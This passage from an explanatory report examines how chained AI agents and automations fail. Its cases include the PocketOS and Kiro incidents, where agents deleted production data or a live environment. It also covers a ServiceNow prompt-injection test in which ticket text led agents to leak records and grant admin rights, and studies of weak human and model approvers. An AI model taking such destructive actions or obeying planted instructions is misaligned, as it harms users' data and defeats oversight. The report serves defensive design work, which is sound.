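| Replacement of the token | A management page showing no active tokens | Rizwan confirms that the page didn't list the exposed token. |

Someone reading the nightly workflow's code would also have found a reassuring comment that the workflow would reuse cached files only if the project's list of dependencies matched exactly. The workflow did compare the list, but only to find the right cache entry, and a matching entry could still contain altered files.

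Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. This approval didn't protect the npm package, because the nightly and production versions of the command-line program were the same package on npm. A token for publishing one could also publish the other without going through Cline's release process.

The incident doesn't fit the narrow definition of a second-order failure. An outsider hijacked the first agent, if the inferred route is correct, and deleting the wrong token was an ordinary mistake. But a review of the triage agent's permissions would not have revealed its connection to the release credentials.

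Most of Cline's repairs removed connections of this kind. The company deleted the AI triage workflows and limited any future automation to read-only work, with no ability to run commands. Workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache. The release workflow now proves its identity to npm each time it publishes, so there is no long-lived token to steal, and every version carries a cryptographic record of the code and workflow run that produced it. When staff replace a credential, they must now check the credential itself, for instance by testing that the old one no longer works.

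### PocketOS and its backups

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking management software to car-rental firms. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day, while he was angry and still didn't know whether anyone could recover the data.

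By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single call. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete anything. The volume contained both the production data and its backups, so both were lost. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

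Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main facts: the request carried a valid token, and Railway's API, the interface other software uses to give it instructions, deleted the volume immediately. He disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full authority, saying that narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear. The backups were also less of a loss than Crane feared. Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion made the ordinary backups "look unavailable". Railway recovered the database, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes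 haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed this.

Deleting the database was a single destructive action, not a cascade, but deleting the backups was a side effect. Anyone who approved the call thinking the backups would survive would have been approving something much more dangerous than they realised. Railway's public *Backups* page mentions this side effect, but only in one easily missed line in a list of caveats at the end.

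The rules for undoing a deletion were just as easy to misjudge. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, but a deletion through the API was permanent. A Railway employee explains this in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. Anyone who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about deletions an agent made through the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

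### Earlier research on linked rules

Researchers studied rules that trigger one another well before language-model agents came into use. Much of this work concerns IFTTT (short for "if this then that"), a service that lets people connect online accounts and household devices. Each rule, called an applet or a recipe, pairs one trigger with one action.

Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), labelled triggers and actions by how private their data is and how trustworthy their source is. An applet is potentially unsafe if it moves private data somewhere more public, or if it lets a less trusted source affect something more trusted. For example, an applet that uploads every new phone photo to a public album can expose a photo the owner meant to keep private. One that saves every email attachment to the user's online storage lets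 strangers put files there. The team's slides, *Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming*, report that 49.9 per cent of 19,323 applets were potentially unsafe. Of all the applets, about 17 per cent had only a secrecy problem, 23 per cent only a trust problem and 10 per cent both.

This figure is about single applets, but the labels are also useful for chains. If every rule moves data only to places that are at least as private, the data can't end up anywhere more public than where it started, however many rules are connected, so a reviewer can check the rules one at a time. This depends on everyone giving each place the same label. Suppose one person's rule copies phone photos to a folder they consider private, and someone else, who thinks the folder is for public pictures, sets up a rule that posts its contents online. Each rule looks safe to the person who wrote it, but together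 they publish the photos.

The supplier chain would fail this check at the first step, because anyone can send an email and the accounting software treats the supplier record as trustworthy.

A rule's author may also be malicious. Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld (2018) showed in *If This Then What?* that a malicious maker of IFTTT applets could secretly leak a user's private photos or location. Zapier and Microsoft Flow, which businesses use to connect their software, were also vulnerable to such attacks.

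Some rules interact without exchanging data. Suppose one rule turns on the heating when the owner's phone is near home, and another opens the windows when the room gets too warm. If the owner stops at a neighbour's house, the two rules can open the windows of an empty home. Later tools for analysing smart homes look for such interactions by recording which devices affect the temperature and which respond to it.

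Labels also produce many false alarms. *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* examined 732 applets that 28 people had installed and found that significantly fewer of them posed a realistic risk to their users than earlier work had suggested. It also found privacy problems that the earlier analyses had not considered, such as applets that monitored people other than the user.

A company that applied these labels to its workflows would probably have to allow many exceptions, because information from customers' emails often needs to reach trusted records. Someone would have to approve each exception, and each approval would cover every later email that took the same route.

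## How delegation and approval pass authority along a chain

A workflow runs when data changes, regardless of why. An agent that takes work from another agent receives a message that reads like an instruction from someone with the authority to give it, and usually has little else to judge by.

### What one agent hands to another

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to summarise the month's unpaid invoices and tells it not to change anything. The agent acts as an orchestrator, which means it splits the job among other agents, called sub-agents. It asks one of them, a finance agent, to go through one supplier's invoices. The finance agent receives the task and whatever context the orchestrator included. It also needs credentials for the accounting system, either its own or ones the orchestrator passes on. The request also implies that the manager wants this done.

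The accounting system checks only the credentials, which contain little information about what was authorized. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It points out that OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to online services, describes permissions as scopes such as "read files". A scope doesn't record what the reading is for, who may receive the results or when the task ends. The credential may also identify only the software that runs the agents, in which case the accounting system can't detect that the manager was involved. The instruction not to change anything exists only as a sentence in the orchestrator's context. If the orchestrator leaves it out of its message and the finance agent's credential allows changes, nothing further down the chain enforces it.

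Surapani and colleagues call the result "authority drift". By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission in effect is broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one the user gave. In their example, a user lets an orchestrator summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the job was read-only, and the sub-agent pays because it has a valid credential.

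The sub-agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's bills, but its caller is another legitimate agent in the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the upstream request as authorized. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to it. Authority is also hard to withdraw, because sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that supervised them.

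Anthropic met the same problem in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent, where a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks each task when it is delegated, while the second model can still compare it with what the user said. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read, but this later check can only attach a warning to the results.

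A stricter approach is to attach the authority to the request itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent's authority should be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a person. Surapani and colleagues describe tokens called macaroons, to which a holder can add restrictions before passing them on. The orchestrator could give the finance agent a token that lets it read only one supplier's invoices and expires at six o'clock. This works for limits that software can check, such as "don't change anything", which can be enforced with a read-only token. An instruction like "don't worry the supplier" is hard to express this way.

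### How a limit becomes a remark

Some limits disappear because nobody repeats them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures this in a system where an orchestrator delegates coding to a sub-agent. The sub-agent has access only to what the orchestrator writes to it and any files left in the workspace, and each call starts a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. On compliance-review tasks, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. The full loss of context was probably larger, because a lost domain rule or stakeholder's answer is harder to detect than a missing field name.

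Other limits survive the handoff, but the next agent no longer treats them as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor summary that somebody wants to send before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and a reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The note to the next agent still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

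The experiment ran 1,296 cases like this on six model configurations. In every case, a reviewer with the full record had already identified the blocker, the unmet condition that should stop the action. A model then wrote a handoff in a particular style, and a separate model call chose an action without seeing the full policy record.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
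| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed it on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Folded it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly framed the matter as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left it for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These rates don't show how often real handoffs fail, because the researchers chose handoff styles that might weaken a blocker and told the next agent to treat the note as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking. An agent that sent the summary under those instructions was arguably doing its job.

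The experiment gives good evidence about which repairs help. Sun and colleagues replayed 64 of the handoffs, most of them damaged, through two versions of the next agent, which chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. Restoring the full description of the blocker reduced this to zero, and restoring everything except the explicit "stop" label reduced it to 7.0 per cent. Telling the agent to check for authorisation before acting reduced it to 1.6 per cent, but the notes were as bad as before. That system would pass a test of the final action alone, even though another agent reading the same note without the extra instruction might still take a forbidden action.

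### The ServiceNow finding

In the finance example, the orchestrator chose to call the finance agent, but agents can also recruit one another without anyone having deliberately connected them. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described such a case in November 2025, involving Now Assist, the AI features of the ServiceNow platform.

Three default settings connected the agents. The default language model supported "agent discovery", which lets the platform find another agent when the first can't finish a task. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and the rest of the team could discover each published agent. Costello writes that most users and even administrators don't know about the background components that do the matching.

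Costello tested two agents that come with the product. One reads incident tickets and categorises them, and the other can read, create and update records. He created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and as that user he filed a ticket containing hostile instructions. When an administrator later asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against such instructions was on throughout.

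The agents acted with the administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly when they blocked the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket and let the administrator's agents open it. The administrator had only asked for a ticket to be sorted, but the first agent trusted the ticket, the second agent trusted the first, and the database granted access based on the administrator's identity.

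ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News reports that the company updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. ServiceNow's reply has some merit, because agents that cooperate need a way to find each other, and an administrator's agents need to do an administrator's work. But the default settings connected the agents before any customer had decided that a ticket reader should be able to reach a record editor.

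Costello recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person reviews each action. He also advises leaving off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run autonomously if any one of them does. He recommends that companies split their agents into small teams with specific tasks and monitor what they do. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring agents, which is a reason to discount its urgency a little. The finding is also a demonstration, with no reported victims. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* confirms that the account an agent runs under and its execution mode are both settings.

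Putting the two agents on separate teams removes the link between them. Supervised mode keeps the link but adds an approver. Costello says this is enough to stop the attack if the approver notices it. In his example, the administrator would see a request to update a ticket from an agent whose job is updating tickets.

### What an approver sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge an agent's requests for approval. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an external auditor the summary totals only. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

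Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests let through | Legitimate requests let through | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
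| The same facts, with relevant events linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the chain. The benefit of linking the events is uncertain, because the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people did equally badly with the last two screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each. Only 20 people used each screen, and they saw far more unsafe requests than an office worker would, which probably made them more suspicious.

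An approver can also mistake a statement of fact for permission. If a scanning agent reports that it found no malware in a file, a later agent may treat the report as permission to install the file. An approver can also read too much into permission that a user did give. Anthropic tested the model that approves actions in auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, and the model let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the model took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence".

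A summary can leave out details that an approver needs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical application for commercial property insurance. A program extracts three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends accepting the application. A junior underwriter approves it based on the summary, although a property of that value needs a senior colleague's signature.

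The junior underwriter's software account let them carry out the approval, but the insurer's rules didn't give them the authority to make it, so a permission check on the account would miss the mistake. If the system stores the three exceptions with the agent's summary, someone can later notice that the summary reduced them to one, whereas subsequent reviewers who have only the summary will have nothing to check it against.

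### Approvals that outlast the facts

Even a well-informed approval can become invalid without anyone noticing. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an insurer lets an agent settle claims with payouts under $5,000 on its own but requires senior review for larger ones. The agent approves a $4,800 payout. Before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it and is still on file, but using it to pay the new amount would skip the senior review.

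Checking the amount again just before payment would catch this case. It wouldn't catch the one in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), where the company blocks a vendor after someone approves its invoice, because the invoice and the amount haven't changed.

Both works propose recording the facts behind an approval and cancelling the permission to act when a relevant fact changes. In Bhadane and colleagues' version, changing the fact back doesn't restore the permission, so if the estimate returned to $4,800, the system would still require a fresh decision. They ran a scripted replay of 42 cases in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. Their system held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the result shows how the method works but shows little about how it would compare with a sensible alternative.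 Two of the four authors work for a vendor in this area.

An action can change after a person approves it, even when the facts stay the same. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether software frameworks for building agents tie an approval to the exact action approved. Of eight measurable cases, three passed, one passed partly and four failed. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves, but a company that assumes its framework has already done so may be relying on an approval given for a different action.

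Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for reauthorisation tire people out and encourage them to click "remember my approval", which creates another permission that can remain in place after the reason for it has gone.

### Three reviewers and one summary

A company that doesn't trust one reviewer may add two more. If each of the three misses 10 per cent of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of bad requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

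Suppose that all three read the same summary, and that for 5 per cent of bad requests the summary is misleading enough to fool everyone. For the other 95 per cent, they work independently as before. The share of bad requests that gets through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, which is roughly 51 times the earlier share.

A fourth reviewer would reduce the figure only to 5.01 per cent, while halving the number of misleading summaries would reduce it to about 2.6 per cent. An auditor who tested the reviewers one at a time would find that each missed about 14.5 per cent of bad requests. If the auditor assumed independence and multiplied those rates, the estimate for requests getting past all three would be 0.3 per cent, which is too low.

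Using different language models as reviewers helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models the same benchmark items and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of them, or 5.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By a standard formula, a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth an estimated k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2.

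In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a different panel of ten models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A company that picks the three best models from one developer may therefore get less independence than it expects.

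These experiments asked models to label or compare pieces of text, and the correlation could be higher or lower when models approve payments or deletions. The formula also measures how much evidence a panel's votes provide, so it can't directly predict how often every judge will miss the same danger. But the models in these studies shared errors even without a misleading summary from another agent.

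The obvious fix is to give the reviewers different evidence. One could read the summary, another the original record, and a third could call the supplier. This takes more work than showing all three the same screen.

### How carefully people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

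A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because even a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. But they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach.

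In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, three reviewers who made independent mistakes would all approve the command almost two thirds of the time.

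Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own company's database might check more carefully. Some of the decline could also arise because careful testers work more slowly and may be less likely to reach 50 prompts. Neither effect seems large enough to make a control with a 13.6 per cent rate dependable.

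Many users skip approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not the script's contents.

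Agents can also produce approval requests faster than anyone can read them. *Approve What, Exactly?* found no limit on pending approvals in any of the seven cases where it could measure this. In five frameworks, the model could produce 20 requests in a single turn.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned its permissions from past approvals would then treat those given out of fatigue as lasting permission. Refusing a request may not set a clear limit either. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had meant to set.

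Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. This may be a better use of their attention, but it only works for steps they can see, so they would miss a hidden workflow.

### The Kiro outage

According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was disrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to it (Landymore, *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*). Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) adds that customers use the system to explore their AWS spending, and that the disruption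 affected parts of mainland China.

Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers hadn't required a second person's approval, which the usual procedure called for.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that one service, Cost Explorer, was briefly interrupted in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem.

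The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but Landymore quotes an Amazon statement that "in both instances, this was user error".

The two sides disagree less about the December outage than their language suggests. The engineer's role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the engineer's excess permissions became more dangerous once they were also available to a tool that could choose to rebuild a live system from scratch. Neither side explains whether Kiro asked for and got approval before deleting the environment, or whether the engineer's setup let it go ahead without asking.

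Like the deletion at PocketOS, the outage involved a single destructive action, and there is no sign that it set off further failures. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A colleague may well object to a plan to delete a live environment, but if they see only an engineer's request for access, they may approve it for the same reasons as anyone else.

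## Payment and trading automations

Approval rules for payments usually depend on the amount, so their gaps are easy to measure. The supplier chain becomes much more expensive once it includes a few of the shortcuts accounts departments use to save time.

### Forty invoices of $4,800

In this constructed example, a company has forty unpaid invoices from a parts supplier, each for a $4,800 delivery. As in the earlier supplier chain, an agent copies new bank details from an email into the supplier's record. A workflow marks the record as "verified" because every required field has a value. A second agent matches the invoices against the company's orders. A rule automatically approves matched invoices under $5,000, and a nightly run pays every approved invoice from a verified supplier. That night, without approval from any person, the run sends $192,000 (40 × $4,800) to the new account, which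 belongs to a fraudster.

| Step | Check | Why it passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent edits the bank details | The agent may edit supplier records, and the account number is well formed | The fraudster gave a real account number |
| Workflow marks the record as verified | Every required field has a value | The edit left no field empty |
| Second agent matches the invoices | Each invoice agrees with an order | The supplier had delivered the parts |
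| Rule approves the invoices | Each invoice is under $5,000 | Each was for $4,800 |
| Nightly run pays the invoices | The invoice has an approval, and the supplier has a "verified" mark | Earlier steps had added both |

The word "verified" caused part of the trouble. Whoever built the workflow used it to mean that the record was complete, but whoever built the nightly run took it to mean that someone had confirmed the details. A clearer label might have exposed the misunderstanding, but the company would still have needed someone to confirm the details.

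The supplier's usual invoices happened to fall below the $5,000 limit, so the fraudster didn't need to know about it. A single invoice for $192,000 would have gone to a manager. The invoices were genuine, so the company still owes the supplier $192,000.

### Two rules for the whole chain

The company could have prevented most or all of the loss with either of these chain-level rules:

- Without a person's approval, the nightly run may send no more than $20,000 a day to any one payee.
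- The run may not pay an account that changed in the past 30 days until an employee has confirmed the change with the supplier, using a phone number that was on file before the change.

The daily limit is cumulative. The run pays an invoice automatically only if that invoice plus everything the run has already sent to the payee that day comes to at most $20,000. The first four invoices total $19,200, so they go through. The fifth would bring the total to $24,000, so it and the remaining 35 wait for a person.

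That cuts the first night's loss by 90 per cent, but if nobody looks at the waiting invoices, the run pays four more each night until it has sent the full $192,000 after ten nights. A second limit over a longer period, such as a month, would prevent this.

The company should keep totals for destination accounts as well as for suppliers. If a fraudster redirected ten suppliers' payments to one account and each supplier had four invoices due, the total for each supplier would be $19,200, but the account would receive $192,000 in one night. The company also has to check and update the total in a single operation. If forty payments were checked at the same moment against a total of zero, all forty would pass.

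A cumulative limit can't detect payments to the wrong account. A supplier that really does bill $192,000 a month will need either a high limit or a manager's regular approval, and the manager will see forty valid invoices even if the account is wrong.

The rule about changed accounts would have held all forty invoices. It requires one phone call for each change of details, which is much less work than forty approvals. The employee must not take the phone number from the email, since a fraudster could answer that call. The confirmation should also apply only to the account number the supplier confirmed, so that a later edit cancels it.

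The best place to enforce this rule is the payment run, because every payment has to go through it, while an edit can reach the supplier record through an agent, a bulk import or an employee. The daily total is still worth having because it also limits losses from unforeseen causes. The company could test both rules by sending a changed account through a test copy of the whole chain.

### Payments that time out

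Both rules depend on the company knowing what it has paid. Suppose the nightly run submits 2,000 payments of $4,800 each, and 1 per cent of them time out, meaning that the bank doesn't reply before the run stops waiting. For 10 of those 20 payments, the bank never received the request. For the other 10, it made the payment but its reply got lost. The run records the same timeout in both cases, so the company doesn't know which of the 20 payments went through.

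If the run never retries, 10 suppliers go unpaid, but if it retries all 20, it pays the other 10 twice, at a cost of $48,000. The daily total wouldn't catch these duplicates, because two payments of $4,800 come to $9,600, well under $20,000.

| What the company does about the 20 payments | Paid once | Paid twice | Unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retries | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Retries blindly | 10 | 10 | 0 |
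| Retries with the original idempotency key | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconciles first, then pays what is missing | 20 | 0 | 0 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. The bank stores each key with the result. If it receives a key it has already processed, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. This makes the payment idempotent, so the run can safely retry it even when several layers of software each repeat the request.

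The idempotency key, which the bank uses to recognize repeated requests, has to identify the payment rather than the attempt. An agent that sees a timeout may write a fresh request with a new key, which the bank would treat as a new payment. Ordinary software, not the agent, should therefore create the key from something that stays the same across retries, such as the company's own number for the invoice. If a second request has the same key but a different amount, the bank should reject it, because one of the amounts must be wrong.

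Keys have other limits. If the bank deletes them after 24 hours, a retry two days later will pay again. If the company switches to another payment provider after a timeout, the new provider won't have the old keys. A key also can't show whether a payment should happen at all, so the company would pay the fraudster forty times even if every key worked perfectly.

Reconciliation means comparing the company's records with those of the bank or supplier. The run would check the 20 payments against the bank's records, mark 10 as paid and send the other 10. This is slower. A payment still being processed may not appear in the bank's records yet, so it's safer to use the original keys for the second attempt as well.

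### Resuming after an outage

The same problem becomes larger when a service fails for a whole day. Microsoft 365, an email and office software service, was disrupted for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft attributed the disruption to a latent software problem that surfaced as network traffic changed and gateway capacity fell. No AI agent caused it, but Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* argues that it raises the question of what an agent may do in the first minutes after access returns.

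The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment and application services closed through the weekend, even after Microsoft had recovered, and reopened them one at a time after checks. They were working again by Monday afternoon, 16 November.

Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical case of a hospital agent that orders medical supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives. A staff member phones and learns that the supplies are already on a truck, but the agent's saved state still lists the order as unconfirmed. If the agent retries when the connection returns, it may order a second shipment. If the hospital stops the agent completely, it may delay supplies it urgently needs.

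An idempotency key would help if the agent sent the same order twice, but not if the employee had placed a replacement order by phone, because that order wouldn't share the agent's key. People find workarounds during an outage, so the agent's records may be wrong even if every system recovers perfectly. The approval may also be out of date if, for instance, the hospital has since spent the money elsewhere or withdrawn the supplier's contract.

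An agent could reasonably resume reading records and preparing drafts immediately. It could also resend a request with its original key if the receiving service still stores that key and the approval is still valid. Other purchases and payments should wait until someone has compared the records on both sides. Eurasia Review adds that the control for pausing an agent must work during the outage, which it may not if staff log in to it through the identity service that has failed.

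### Knight Capital in 2012

Regulators have documented much larger failures in trading systems, though none of the software involved used a language model. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital traded uncontrollably for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

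Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using a part of the router's code that counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest the old code, which was still there.

In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares.

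Knight Capital's router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. The payment run has the same problem after a timeout, since a sender that receives no confirmation that a payment succeeded may keep sending it.

Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were genuine. It had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

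Knight's staff might have caught the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. The company's system sent employees 97 automated emails that mentioned the fault, starting at about 8 a.m., but nobody acted on them in time. After trading went wrong, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

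Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

This was a cascade in OWASP's sense, not a second-order failure, because it began with a missed server and defective code. But it is good evidence for cumulative limits, because an automatic cap on the firm's total position could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the cause. An SEC rule already required such a cap. By the end of November 2011, brokers with direct market access had to have controls to block orders that would exceed preset total credit or capital limits, and orders that appeared to be duplicates. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

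### The flash crash of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same day. It closed 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash and released their staff's joint findings on 30 September. The CFTC lists the findings in its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

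To protect its shares against a fall in the market, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule can create a feedback loop. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the selling alarms them and volume doubles to 20,000, the program sells 1,800. High volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are quickly passing the same contracts to one another, and a program that ignores price can't distinguish these cases.

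Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the joint report, describes how important participants withdrew from the market, leaving so few buyers that some securities traded at absurd prices. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton explains that arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the disruption to other venues within minutes. He also says there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

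The flash crash is closer to a second-order failure than Knight's loss was. The selling program did what its user had asked, and traders who stop buying in a falling market are usually being prudent. A price limit would probably have reduced the damage. But no participant could see how all the others would respond, and the program would have passed a test against its instructions.

### What payment protocols for agents record

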